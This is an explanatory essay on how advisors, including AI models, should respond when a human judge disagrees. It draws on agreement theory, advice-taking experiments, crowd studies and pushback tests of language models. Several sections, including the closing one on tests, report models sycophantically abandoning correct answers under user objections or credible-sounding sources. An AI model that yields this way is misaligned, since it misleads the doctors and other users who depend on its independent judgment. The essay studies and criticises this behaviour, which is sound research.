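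Agreement doesn't guarantee that the two have used everything they know. In another example from the review, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret and want the probability that the numbers match. Each thinks it is 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree immediately and would learn nothing by repeating that number. If Alice said "I rolled a six", Bob could settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because tiny irregularities in the dice would make each stated probability reveal the roll. But people can't infer a die roll from the difference between 16.6% and 16.7%. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) also notes that two parties who keep talking can fall in and out of agreement, so their first agreement can be premature.

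### Protocols for a person and an AI model

These theorems assume perfect Bayesian reasoners with identical priors, which don't exist. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a condition that a computer program can meet. Its example is also a doctor with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than she has seen, but she can notice how a patient reacts to touch, for example.

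Each day, the model and the doctor consider a new case. The model states a probability, the doctor replies with hers, and they take turns revising until the two numbers are close. Both then learn the true outcome. Conversation calibration requires the model's probabilities to match how often the event happens, given what the doctor has just said. For example, across all the days when the doctor has just said 30% and the model answers 60%, the event must happen 60% of the time. The doctor's replies must meet the same condition.

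An AI that capitulates would fail this test. On some days it first favours malaria, the doctor answers that she is 75% sure of G6PD deficiency, and the AI then also says 75%. In the example above, G6PD deficiency is the right diagnosis on only 35% of those days. To pass, the AI would have to say 35% and keep malaria as the more likely diagnosis.

If both sides meet the condition, then after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds their predictions are within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days. Their final predictions on those days also have a lower squared error than either side's first ones. For agreement within ten percentage points on 90% of days, the bound allows as many as 1,000 rounds. When the two exchange only recommended actions, such as which test to order, the bound is 1/(εδ), where ε now measures how much worse one party thinks the other's recommendation is than its own. That is 100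 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1. The feedback requirement is probably harder to meet in practice, because a chatbot that suggests a blood smear usually never learns what the smear showed.

Agreement under this protocol still doesn't ensure that the two have pooled their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) works out when it does. The main condition is that whenever the combined information would improve on a constant guess, at least one party's information must improve on it a little by itself. The dice fail this condition because neither roll is useful alone. The malaria case meets it because the doctor and the AI are each better than chance.

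Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which Alice and Bob lose evidence if they share only their answers and not their probabilities. In one version, Alice's first clue puts option A at 70%. Bob's clue lowers it to 55%, so he still answers A. Alice has another clue that, combined with Bob's, lowers it to 45%, which makes B the better choice. If Bob reports 55%, she can work this out. If he just answers A, she can't tell that his evidence pointed the other way, and she stays with A. Sharing only answers leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time in this version. An AI that holds its ground should therefore say that malaria is still more likely, at about two in three, instead of just repeating "malaria".

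This helps only if the stated probabilities are accurate. Shi and colleagues also gave pairs of AI agents half a maze each and had them choose every move together. For three of the four language models tested, stating probabilities in words worked no better than naming a move. When a small program, trained on mazes with known solutions, corrected each stated probability using the previous one, success rates at least doubled after four rounds. For one model, a crude rule against moving up or left, moves that were rarely correct in these mazes, did about as well, so some of the gain did not depend on subtle differences in uncertainty.

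In their theory, a correction can work as long as a in the formula is above zero, because the announced number then still depends on the advisor's own evidence. Someone who knows the other party's last report and has seen enough past cases can recover the honest probability. If a is zero, the report reflects only the other party's opinion, so no one can recover the honest probability from it.

### Why an advisor might report what the judge thinks

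Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, offers one explanation from the economics of employment for why an advisor would give in without a good reason. Prendergast considers firms that pay for performance but can judge it only subjectively.

In the model's basic form, a boss needs to know a number X. She can check her employee's report only against her own rough estimate B, so she pays him more the closer his report is to B.

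The scheme works while B stays secret. The employee wants to guess B, and because B is X plus noise, his best guess of B is also his best guess of X. He therefore works hard and reports honestly. Once he learns B, his best report is B, whatever his own work has shown. If he gets only a hint of B, he shades his report toward it. In both cases, the boss pays for a report that partly or wholly repeats her own opinion.

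Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay, so that employees have no reason to slant their reports, though it then can't use pay to make them work harder. The desire to conform also tends to centralise decisions, which makes sense if employees' reports add less and less to what the boss already thinks.

The post on Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain, whereas a boss in this model should hide hers until the last moment. It suggests that such bosses want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. The objection describes offices fairly, but the model's basic mechanism still holds.

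AI models are in a very similar position. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often have only their own opinions to check an answer against. Shapira and colleagues review earlier research that found raters prefer responses that agree with the user. Users also tend to state their opinion early, like the bosses in the blog post.

Evidence from Shapira and colleagues complicates this account. They told the same models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in the other that only an independent grader checking facts would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. An employee who flatters his boss for money would presumably stop when she can't see the report. But training could still be the cause, because a model that learned to agree when agreement earned high ratings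 might keep agreeing regardless of who reads the answer.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all of the doctor's objections alike, but she is surer about some patients than others. Suppose that for half of them she is confident and right 95% of the time, and for the other half she is guessing and right 55% of the time. Her average is still 75%. If she says which group a patient belongs to, the AI should yield when she is confident, because her 95% beats its 85%, and keep its own answer when she is guessing. The team is then right for 95% of the first half and 85% of the second, or 90% overall. The team can reach this figure without the AI examining any of her arguments, but only if her confidence tracks her accuracy.

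A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In a second version of Aumann's coin example, the two people may have tossed the coin several times, and neither knows how often the other did. Three heads and one tail lead to a probability of 2/3, just as a single head does. An advisor that hears "two in three" can't tell how much to change its own estimate.

**Shared errors.** If the doctor and the AI learned from the same textbooks, they will be wrong together more often. If both are wrong for 1,000 of the 10,000 patients instead of 375, with the same individual accuracies, then only the AI is right for 1,500 patients and only the doctor is right for 500. The threshold for yielding rises from 1.89 to 3, the ceiling drops from 96.25% to 90%, and the AI with c = 0.8 and s = 0.2 brings the team to only 86%. When the two really agree, they are right 87.5% of the time, down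 from 94%.

**Private information.** The doctor may have information that the AI lacks. Suppose that for 20% of patients she has made an observation that settles the diagnosis. If she objects without mentioning it, the AI can't distinguish that objection from her others, so it can't yield to the right ones. If she reports the observation whenever she has one, and the AI yields in those cases and no others, the team is right for all of those patients and for 85% of the rest, or 88% overall.

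Nalisnick and colleagues study the same difficulty in systems that assign each case to either a human or a model. Assigning cases well requires knowing where each is better, which the system can't fully determine when the human relies on information it never receives. An AI deciding whether to give in faces the same problem. It can estimate how often doctors like this one are right, but it can't infer from a bare "I disagree" that she has felt the girl's spleen.

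## Experiments with human judges and human advisors

The calculations so far were mostly for a judge who uses advice sensibly, but psychologists have found that most people give advice too little weight. People also tend to trust advisors who agree with them, so they may not notice when an advisor has stopped thinking independently.

### How much weight people give to advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran three studies of egocentric discounting and a fourth on how much people would pay for advice. The judges gave advice less weight than their own opinions, even though they could tell good advice from poor. They also quickly formed a view of each advisor, and the results suggest that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

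*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) measured how much accuracy people lose through this habit. Thirty students estimated the years of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, along with their first answer and another student's estimate, which a computer drew at random from a pool of 50. In the sample question about the opening of the Suez Canal, the student's first answer is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint of the two answers is less than two years off.

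The students earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. On average they moved only 27% of the way towards it. In the Suez example, that would give 1885, 16 years off. The advisors were slightly more accurate than the students, and Yaniv calculates that the best average weight on the advice would have been 44%.

Even so, the advice cut the students' average error by a fifth, from 56 years to 45. Giving it 17 percentage points more weight on every question would have reduced the error by only another 3 to 6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yaniv concludes that considering a second opinion at all matters more than giving it exactly the right weight.

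But the second opinion has to contain independent information. In another of Yaniv's studies, 76 people received "advice" that a computer had generated by adding a fixed number of years to their own first answer or subtracting it from that answer. None of them noticed. They gave this advice between 23 and 38% weight, depending on how much they knew and how far the advice was from their first answer. The students had given real advice about the same weight. Average error barely changed, from 66 years to 63. So people can give ordinary weight to an advisor who knows only what they have just told it.

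People also give less weight to advice that is far from their own opinion, at least if they know the subject well. In a study with 48 people, the more knowledgeable half gave 33% weight to advice about 24 years from their own estimate, but only 17% to advice about 94 years away. The distant advice still shifted their estimates more, because 17% of 94 years is 16 years, while 33% of 24 years is only 8. An advisor that softens its answer to be closer to the judge's therefore gets more weight but changes the judge's answer less.

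Later experiments find similar weights. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. The judge's age, sex and culture made no difference. A good description can also lead judges to give too much weight to inaccurate advice.

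### Averaging and choosing

In Yaniv's first study, judges gave the advice 30% weight or less in 58% of answers and 70% or more in 22%. Many judges seem to decide whose estimate is better and then stay close to it, so an average weight of 27% doesn't mean that people usually move about a quarter of the way toward the advice.

*Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) compared this strategy, which it calls choosing, with averaging the two estimates. In its model, the better strategy depends on how likely the judge is to recognise the better estimate, how much the two people differ in accuracy, and how far their estimates rest on the same information. Averaging was better in most situations. Choosing is better when one person is much more accurate and the judge can easily tell who it is, and its advantage grows if the two share a bias.

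People do the opposite of what would work best according to the model. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that judges in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate in nearly half of cases and averaged the two in only about a fifth. In the remaining cases, they mostly weighted the two unequally.

Bednarik and Schultze's own model shows that choosing one estimate can be less accurate than combining the two. Suppose the advisor's error variance is half the judge's, but the judge overrates herself and believes the advisor's is one and a half times her own. If she chooses the estimate she thinks is better, she keeps her own and gains nothing from the advice. If she weights the estimates according to her mistaken belief, she gives the advice 40% and reduces her error variance by 56%. A plain average would reduce it by 62.5%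 without requiring her to know who was better.

It isn't clear why people favour their own estimates. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) found that people averaged when they combined two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own, even though both groups had received the same feedback on past accuracy. Two common explanations are that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's, and that they think they are better than others. Neither explained the results adequately.

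Telling people how good their advisor is doesn't solve the problem either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and received advice from seven artificial advisors. In one of the two experiments, the researchers told participants how accurate they and each advisor were, but participants still gave their own judgments too much weight. Their use of advice was furthest from optimal when the advisor was good, which may be why Yaniv found so little room for improvement when advisors were about as accurate as the students.

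*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter on the same kind of experiment, defends discounting advice as a reasonable habit. People would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but outside it, trusting too easily can have very bad results. This is a fair point about advisors who might mislead, but discounting doesn't protect a judge from an advisor who repeats her own estimate, because she ends up with that estimate whatever weight she gives the advice.

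### Judges who reveal their opinion when they ask

In the experiments above, the advisors had not seen the judge's estimate. In everyday life they often have, because the judge mentions it when asking for advice. In an example from a newsletter on the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (OBHDP, 2024), someone planning a project asks a colleague how long it will take. If she adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?", she gives the colleague an anchor.

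In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people who wanted a number included anchors in 20 to 50% of their requests, both in natural settings and in the laboratory. Larrick (2026) puts the share at about a third in a talk abstract, *Including anchors when seeking advice*.

Reif and colleagues ran five preregistered studies (they published their plans before collecting the data) with 6,981 people in total. People were more likely to include an anchor when they wanted to seem capable and hard-working, and less likely when they were trying not to influence the advisor. Anchors did make a better impression, but they also made it harder for advisors to form their own judgment. The advisors then shared some of the seekers' errors, so averaging the two opinions removed less error and the final decisions were less accurate.

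The amount of accuracy lost to an anchor depends on how far it pulls the advice. By the earlier calculations, a mild pull does little harm to a judge who weights both opinions equally, but most judges give advice less weight than their own opinion and so lose more accuracy.

People presumably care less about impressing an AI model than a colleague, so they might give it fewer anchors. But they also reveal their opinion because it is already on their mind. In two further preregistered studies with 2,109 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, found that the more people engaged with a decision before asking for advice, the more likely they were to reveal their own view.

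This complicates the usual advice to think first and ask afterwards. The German trainees who work out a diagnosis before consulting a language model follow this advice, but they may be more likely to include that diagnosis in their question.

One alternative is for the judge not to form an opinion before seeing advice. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) reports three studies in which people estimated the calories in foods with the help of other people's estimates. Those who could not form their own estimate beforehand were more accurate, because they had no opinion to favour, but less confident. This may work well when a judge has many advisors, since Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that people otherwise give advisors about the same total weight whether there are two or eight. A doctor with a single AI advisor would be giving up one of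 only two opinions, so she would do better to write down her diagnosis and not mention it when she asks the AI.

### Agreement that raises confidence but not accuracy

A judge who has influenced her advisor may also become too sure of her answer. Yaniv and colleagues tested this in their work on spurious consensus, again with calorie estimates. People revised their estimates after seeing other opinions. The researchers sampled these opinions either independently or in a way that made them depend on one another and therefore agree more.

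People judged more accurately with the independent opinions but were more confident with the dependent ones. Yaniv and colleagues report that people made this mistake even though they knew on each trial how the researchers had sampled the opinions. A warning that an AI model tends to agree with its users might therefore do little to reduce users' confidence in judgments based on its advice. The proposed explanation is that people notice how consistent opinions are but neglect why they are consistent. When independent opinions conflict, people underestimate how much they can learn from them.

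Agreement is often a reasonable sign of accuracy. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) shows with simulations and mathematical arguments that when people make independent and unbiased estimates, those whose answers agree tend to be more accurate. In the paper's experiments, participants trusted agreement less if the people who agreed were systematically biased. So people sometimes consider the source of agreement, but the calorie experiment suggests they don't do so reliably.

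### When agreement alone earns trust

An advisor's habit of agreeing also affects how much people trust its later advice. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) studied this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, then said which box held more dots and how sure they were. They then heard a recorded advisor's opinion and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answer was right about 70% of the time.

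In one experiment, 46 people worked with four advisors. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one agreed with the participant's first answer 80% of the time and the other 60%. To arrange this, the researchers controlled how often each advisor agreed when the participant was right and when she was wrong. From their design we can work out what each advisor's opinion was worth:

| Advisor | Agrees when judge is right | Agrees when judge is wrong | Judge's chance of being right after agreement | Judge's chance of being right after disagreement |
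|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees often | 93% | 50% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% accurate, agrees less | 79% | 17% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, agrees often | 79% | 83% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% accurate, agrees less | 64% | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The inaccurate advisor who agreed often was slightly more likely to agree when the judge was wrong than when she was right. Agreement from this advisor should therefore have made her a little less confident, and disagreement should have made her a little more confident. The accurate advisor who agreed less was the most informative by one of the researchers' measures. This advisor nearly always disagreed when the judge was wrong, so agreement was strong evidence that the judge was right.

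Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They gave higher trust ratings to the accurate advisors, and somewhat higher ratings to those who agreed often, even when accuracy was equal. The other half got no feedback after each answer. Their ratings depended on how often the advisor agreed, and accuracy had no detectable effect.

Participants' behavior was more sensible than what they said. Even without feedback, accurate advisors changed participants' answers more than inaccurate ones did, although agreement had a larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence in place of feedback: a judge takes disagreement as a sign that the advisor is unreliable when she is sure of her answer, and holds it against the advisor less when she is guessing.

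This method works when the advisor is independent. In an earlier experiment with independent advisors, people trusted and followed the accurate ones more, and feedback made no reliable difference. If a judge is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, a more accurate independent advisor will also agree with her more often. An advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of the questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%.

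Judges can use the same arithmetic to spot an advisor who echoes them. A perfect advisor would agree with this judge only 70% of the time, because she is wrong the other 30%. If an advisor agrees with her more often than she is right, some of that agreement must be on wrong answers. A doctor who knows roughly how accurate she is could apply this check to an AI model that almost never contradicts her.

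A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, used advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. When participants were right, one advisor agreed more often if they were confident, and another agreed more often if they were unsure. Participants who got no feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor who backed their confident judgments, although the gap between that advisor and the one who backed their unsure judgments could have been due to chance. Participants who got feedback preferred the advisor who backed them when they were right but unsure, which is when support is most useful. Pescetelli and Yeung note that people in health and education often rely on advice without quickly learning whether it was right. In those fields, an AI model could earn trust by confirming what its users already firmly believe.

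### Advice in a conversation

Kämmer and colleagues note that judges in such experiments typically decide within minutes, with only a small payment at stake. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* adds that most of these opinions are not strictly advice, because nobody gave them to help the judge. The judges also couldn't argue with their advisors, so a weight of 27% describes how people treat an estimate that doesn't change. We can't infer from it how they would react if an advisor retracted an estimate.

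A conversation might also improve the advice. An advisor who knows what the judge thinks can address her particular mistake, for example by telling the doctor which of the girl's symptoms her diagnosis doesn't explain. The third dot experiment offers some support for this, because the advisor who backed correct but hesitant judgments was the most informative of the three. But the researchers programmed that advisor with the right answers, and a real advisor can't tell from the judge's opinion alone whether she is right.

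The studies of anchors by Reif and colleagues are a more direct test because real advisors saw what the seeker thought, and they found that accuracy fell. But the test is narrow, because an advisor who sees only "eight weeks" doesn't know why the seeker expects the project to take that long and so has little to respond to.

People seem to make better joint decisions when they exchange more than a number. Pescetelli and Yeung describe an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs who could talk beat their more accurate member even without being told after each decision whether they had been right, while pairs who got this feedback but couldn't talk did not. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* argues that people can safely discount bare opinions because they can persuade one another with arguments. An advisor can keep the benefit of discussion and stay independent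 by giving its own answer before it responds to the judge's reasoning.

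## Experiments on crowds whose members see each other's answers

At a livestock show in Plymouth, people paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, found that the median of 787 guesses was less than 1% too high. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected several errors using Galton's papers and found that the average guess, 1,197 pounds, was exactly the true weight.

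Those competitors wrote their guesses on separate cards. In later experiments, people saw each other's answers and could revise their own, as a doctor and an AI model do in a conversation.

### More agreement without a better average

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, each student alone in a cubicle. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. They answered each question in five rounds and earned money whenever an answer came close to the truth. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and neither for the remaining two.

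A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high. The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, but the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses so that extreme ones count for less. The geometric mean for the murder question was 174.

When students saw others' answers, their own became much less diverse, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's answers, so a range around the middle answers had to include about one more person on each side to contain it than in groups that saw no other answers. Yet the students were substantially more confident in their answers than on the questions they answered alone.

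An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to interpret this result:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from the group's average. Suppose two people estimate a distance as 400 and 600 kilometres when the true distance is 450. Their average, 500, has a squared error of 2,500. The diversity is 10,000, and the members' average squared error is 12,500. If both people then change their estimates to 500, the diversity falls to zero and the members' average squared error falls to 2,500, but the group's average is no more accurate than before.

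When diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, members must have become more accurate on average. Some of the students' extra confidence was therefore justified, though the experiment doesn't show how much. Spurious consensus is more dangerous for an outsider who consults the whole group, because the group's average is no better than before but its members now agree and feel surer.

### When influence improves the average

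Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence could make a group's average estimate more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. People in the decentralised 40-person networks saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own twice. Everyone in these networks had the same number of connections, so no one's position gave them extra influence. A control group could also revise their answers but saw no one else's.

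In the 13 decentralised networks, diversity fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. Becker's dissertation of the same title (2018) reports that the error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. In the control group, neither of these errors changed reliably.

The main explanation is that people who were more accurate revised less. Suppose the true number is 100 and three people estimate 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. Each sees the average of the other two. If everyone moves halfway towards it, they end at 122.5, 130 and 137.5, and the average is still 130. If the first person stays at 100 and the others move as before, the average falls to 122.5, because the accurate person now has more influence on it.

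Accurate people tended to revise less even when the researchers held constant how far each person's answer was from everyone else's, though the correlation between a person's error and the size of her revision fell from 0.41 to 0.25. Groups in which accuracy was more strongly linked to smaller revisions also improved more. Being accurate on one question barely predicted being accurate on another, so the accurate people were not a fixed set of experts. They presumably revised less when they felt sure about the particular question.

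Part of the improvement in the median has a simpler explanation. When people estimate large quantities, most guess too low and a few guess very high, so the mean lies above the median. Most people who move towards the mean therefore raise their estimates, often bringing them closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that this caused a slight improvement in their data. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* also treats the spread of first guesses as changing the effect of influence. But movement towards the mean can't explain why the mean itself improved, because if everyone in a decentralised network had moved equally, the mean would not have changed.

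The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Becker's dissertation uses simulations to argue that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of this size. It also cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data by Madirolas and de Polavieja, who found that students closer to the truth revised their answers less there too. Their paper *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this resistance to get better estimates from a group.

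Resistance to changing an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right when people are confidently wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* defines a tricky question as one that people are likely to answer wrongly and with confidence, which is different from one they find hard. In its experiments, a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided.

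### One member with most of the influence

Becker and colleagues also built centralised networks, in which one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others. Those 39 saw only the central person's answer, while the central person saw the average of the others' answers.

Averaged over all questions, influence in these networks didn't reliably help or harm accuracy. But the error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The central person didn't have to be more accurate than the group to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central answer of 120 is further off than the mean but still pulls it toward the truth.

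Diversity fell by 42%, almost exactly as much as in the decentralised networks, so an outsider could not have told from the members' agreement alone whether they had followed the more accurate people or the best-connected one.

The central people's own average error fell by about a fifth after two revisions. They could learn from the group because its first answers did not depend on theirs.

### Votes and herding

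*The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) shows that when people see each other's answers to a yes-or-no question, the majority tends to grow, whether it is right or wrong. People who already agree with the majority have little reason to switch, so most of those who change their answers come from the minority.

Exchanging numbers before the vote doesn't always prevent this. In one of their examples, a team can buy software for $100,000 or build it for less, but the members don't know what building would cost. Before they talk, their estimates of that cost average $132,500, and 60% vote against building. Afterwards the average is $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80% vote against building because two more members' estimates have risen above $100,000.

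In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) studied groups whose members vote one after another. People in such groups tend to herd, following earlier voters even against their own judgment.

An invented example shows how following other people's answers can help each voter but harm the group. Suppose 15 people are each right 70% of the time on their own. If they vote independently, the majority is right 95% of the time, in line with Condorcet's theorem. Now suppose they vote in turn, and each person follows the leading answer once it is at least two votes ahead. This is sensible, because a lead of two outweighs one person's own judgment. The average voter's accuracy rises to 81%, but the majority's falls to 84%, because once the lead reaches two, everyone after that copies and adds no information.

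Frey and van de Rijt found the same pattern in the laboratory. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (European University Institute, 2020) describes groups of 10 to 14 people who answered 30 questions with two options each. Some groups could see how often earlier voters had chosen each option, and others could not. On the 25 questions that most people got right on their own, the independent groups reached a correct majority 179 times out of 200, compared with 160 for the groups that could see earlier votes. Individual votes were nevertheless more accurate when people could see earlier votes.

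In a second experiment, with up to 100 voters per group, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but wrong majorities on hard questions were self-sustaining. In the researchers' model, the first few votes can greatly affect the outcome. If 60% of people would answer correctly alone and influence is fairly strong, a long sequence of votes can settle with either 98% or only 19% of voters right.

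Seeing other people's answers can also help a group correct a mistake that most of its members share. On questions that most people got wrong alone, groups of 100 reached a correct majority 30% of the time when members could see earlier votes, compared with 9% when they voted independently. The smaller online groups showed no benefit. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes may lead later voters to notice what they would have missed.

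The paper's main result concerns people who vote without first recording an independent answer. According to the paper, groups in other experiments did better when everyone voted independently first and then revised. If a doctor announces her diagnosis before the AI has answered, the two form a sequence in which the AI answers second.

### What carries over to a team of two

Influence helps when the less accurate people revise their answers more, and hurts when people defer to status or insistence that has little to do with accuracy.

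For two people who estimate a number, we can calculate the effect. If the judge moves a fraction j of the way towards the AI's first estimate, and the AI moves a fraction k of the way towards hers, the average of their revised estimates gives the AI's first estimate a weight of

(1 + j − k) / 2

Take again the judge who is typically off by 20 kilometres and an AI that is typically off by 10, with unrelated errors:

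| Movement after seeing the other's estimate | Weight on the AI's first estimate | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Both move equally, or neither moves | 50% | 11.2 km |
| Judge moves 60%, AI stays | 80% | 8.9 km |
| AI moves 60%, judge stays | 20% | 16.1 km |
| AI moves all the way, judge stays | 0% | 20 km |

An AI that always moves towards the human is therefore harmful whenever the AI is the more accurate of the two. If instead the judge is typically off by 10 kilometres and the AI by 20, the AI should move more than she does. If she keeps her answer, the average of the two answers is most accurate when the AI moves 60% of the way towards hers, which gives a typical error of 8.9 kilometres.

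The AI can't treat a senior doctor's refusal to change her answer as proof that she is right. The crowd experiments partly support treating persistence as evidence of accuracy, but the correlation was modest (0.25). It also came from anonymous people who earned more for accurate answers and had no authority to defend. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded persuasion, group pressure and rank, all of which can affect a conversation with a senior doctor.

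A pair also has no other members whose errors might offset its own. If one member's estimate moves 40 kilometres the wrong way, the average shifts by one kilometre in a group of 40 but by 20 in a pair. When the two must choose between diagnoses, there is no majority to outvote a mistaken member.

The other difference is that one member of the pair has the final say. The averages in the table assume that someone combines both revised estimates, but normally only the judge's final answer counts. Even if the AI keeps its estimate, which is the better one, the accuracy of her answer depends on how far she moves towards it. She is typically off by 10 kilometres if she moves 60% of the way, and by about 14 if she moves only 30%, as many judges do.

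In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied 10 data sets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection, and found that people whose first judgment conflicted with correct AI advice adopted the advice only 34% of the time. They then used the recorded decisions to calculate what would happen if a human and an AI judged each case independently and a second human, also unaided, decided the cases where they disagreed. In every data set, this arrangement was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It makes the team a small crowd of independent judges again, but the first person gives up the final say, and the second has to judge between 22 and 49% of the cases, depending on the data set.

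## Tests of how AI models respond when a user disagrees

When a person and an AI model judge a case separately, neither can give in to the other. In a conversation, the model sees the person's objection and has to respond. Researchers use a simple test to measure how it does so.

### The pushback test

A tester asks a model a question with a known answer, objects to the reply and records whether the model changes its answer. Shapira and colleagues, for example, have the model answer a multiple-choice question. A scripted user then asks "Are you sure?" and says she believes a different option is correct. The model may reply only with a letter, which makes scoring easy. Changes from right to wrong count toward the unwarranted yielding rate, and changes from wrong to right count toward the warranted one.

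In a shorter version, the user states her belief along with the question, and the tester compares the model's answer with the one it gives when she states no belief. Shapira and colleagues found that, for the same question and wrong suggestion, whether a model followed the user in one version had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether it followed her in the other.

Early tests found that models often gave in when users disagreed. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people tend to give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. In the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, challenging a model's answers made it less accurate. In *SycEval*, a 2025 test with mathematical and medical questions, Fanous and colleagues found that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. According to a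 summary by the United Nations University, models that had given in once kept siding with the user 78.5% of the time. Developers have since replaced the models in these tests.

The 14.7% is a share of all cases, so it understates the share of right answers that models abandoned. That share would be 29% if the models had first answered half the questions correctly, and 16% if they had first answered 90% correctly.

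### Why right-to-wrong changes are not enough

A low count of right-to-wrong changes can mean that a model recognises weak objections, or that it never changes its answers. The earlier example, in which the doctor diagnoses 75% of patients correctly and the AI 85%, shows how misleading the count can be. Suppose a tester objects to every answer the AI gives, and the AI yields at the same rates as it would with the doctor. There are only two possible diagnoses, so each change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

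| How the AI responds to an objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | AI's accuracy after the tester's objections | Team accuracy with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Usually yields when wrong, seldom when right | 20% | 80% | 80% | 89.75% |
| Yields at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 15% | 75% |

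The AI that never yields scores highest in the test, but the second AI works better with the doctor, by almost five percentage points. The second AI loses accuracy in the test because the tester objects to all of its right answers. The doctor would object to only a quarter of them, since she usually reaches the same diagnosis herself.

To find a good advisor, a tester has to challenge wrong answers as well as right ones. Varying the evidence behind the objection also helps, because a good advisor should respond differently to a bare opinion than to a laboratory result.

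### What makes current models change their answers

Shapira and colleagues did both in October 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions with up to ten options each.

The first experiments used only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, and added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. This option was the wrong answer that another model had scored highest, which was meant to make it tempting. Different versions attributed the claim to the user herself, someone she had asked, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model had called.

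Every kind of source led models to change correct answers. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the user more often than another person without credentials. The lookup tool was especially likely to change a model's answer, but most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

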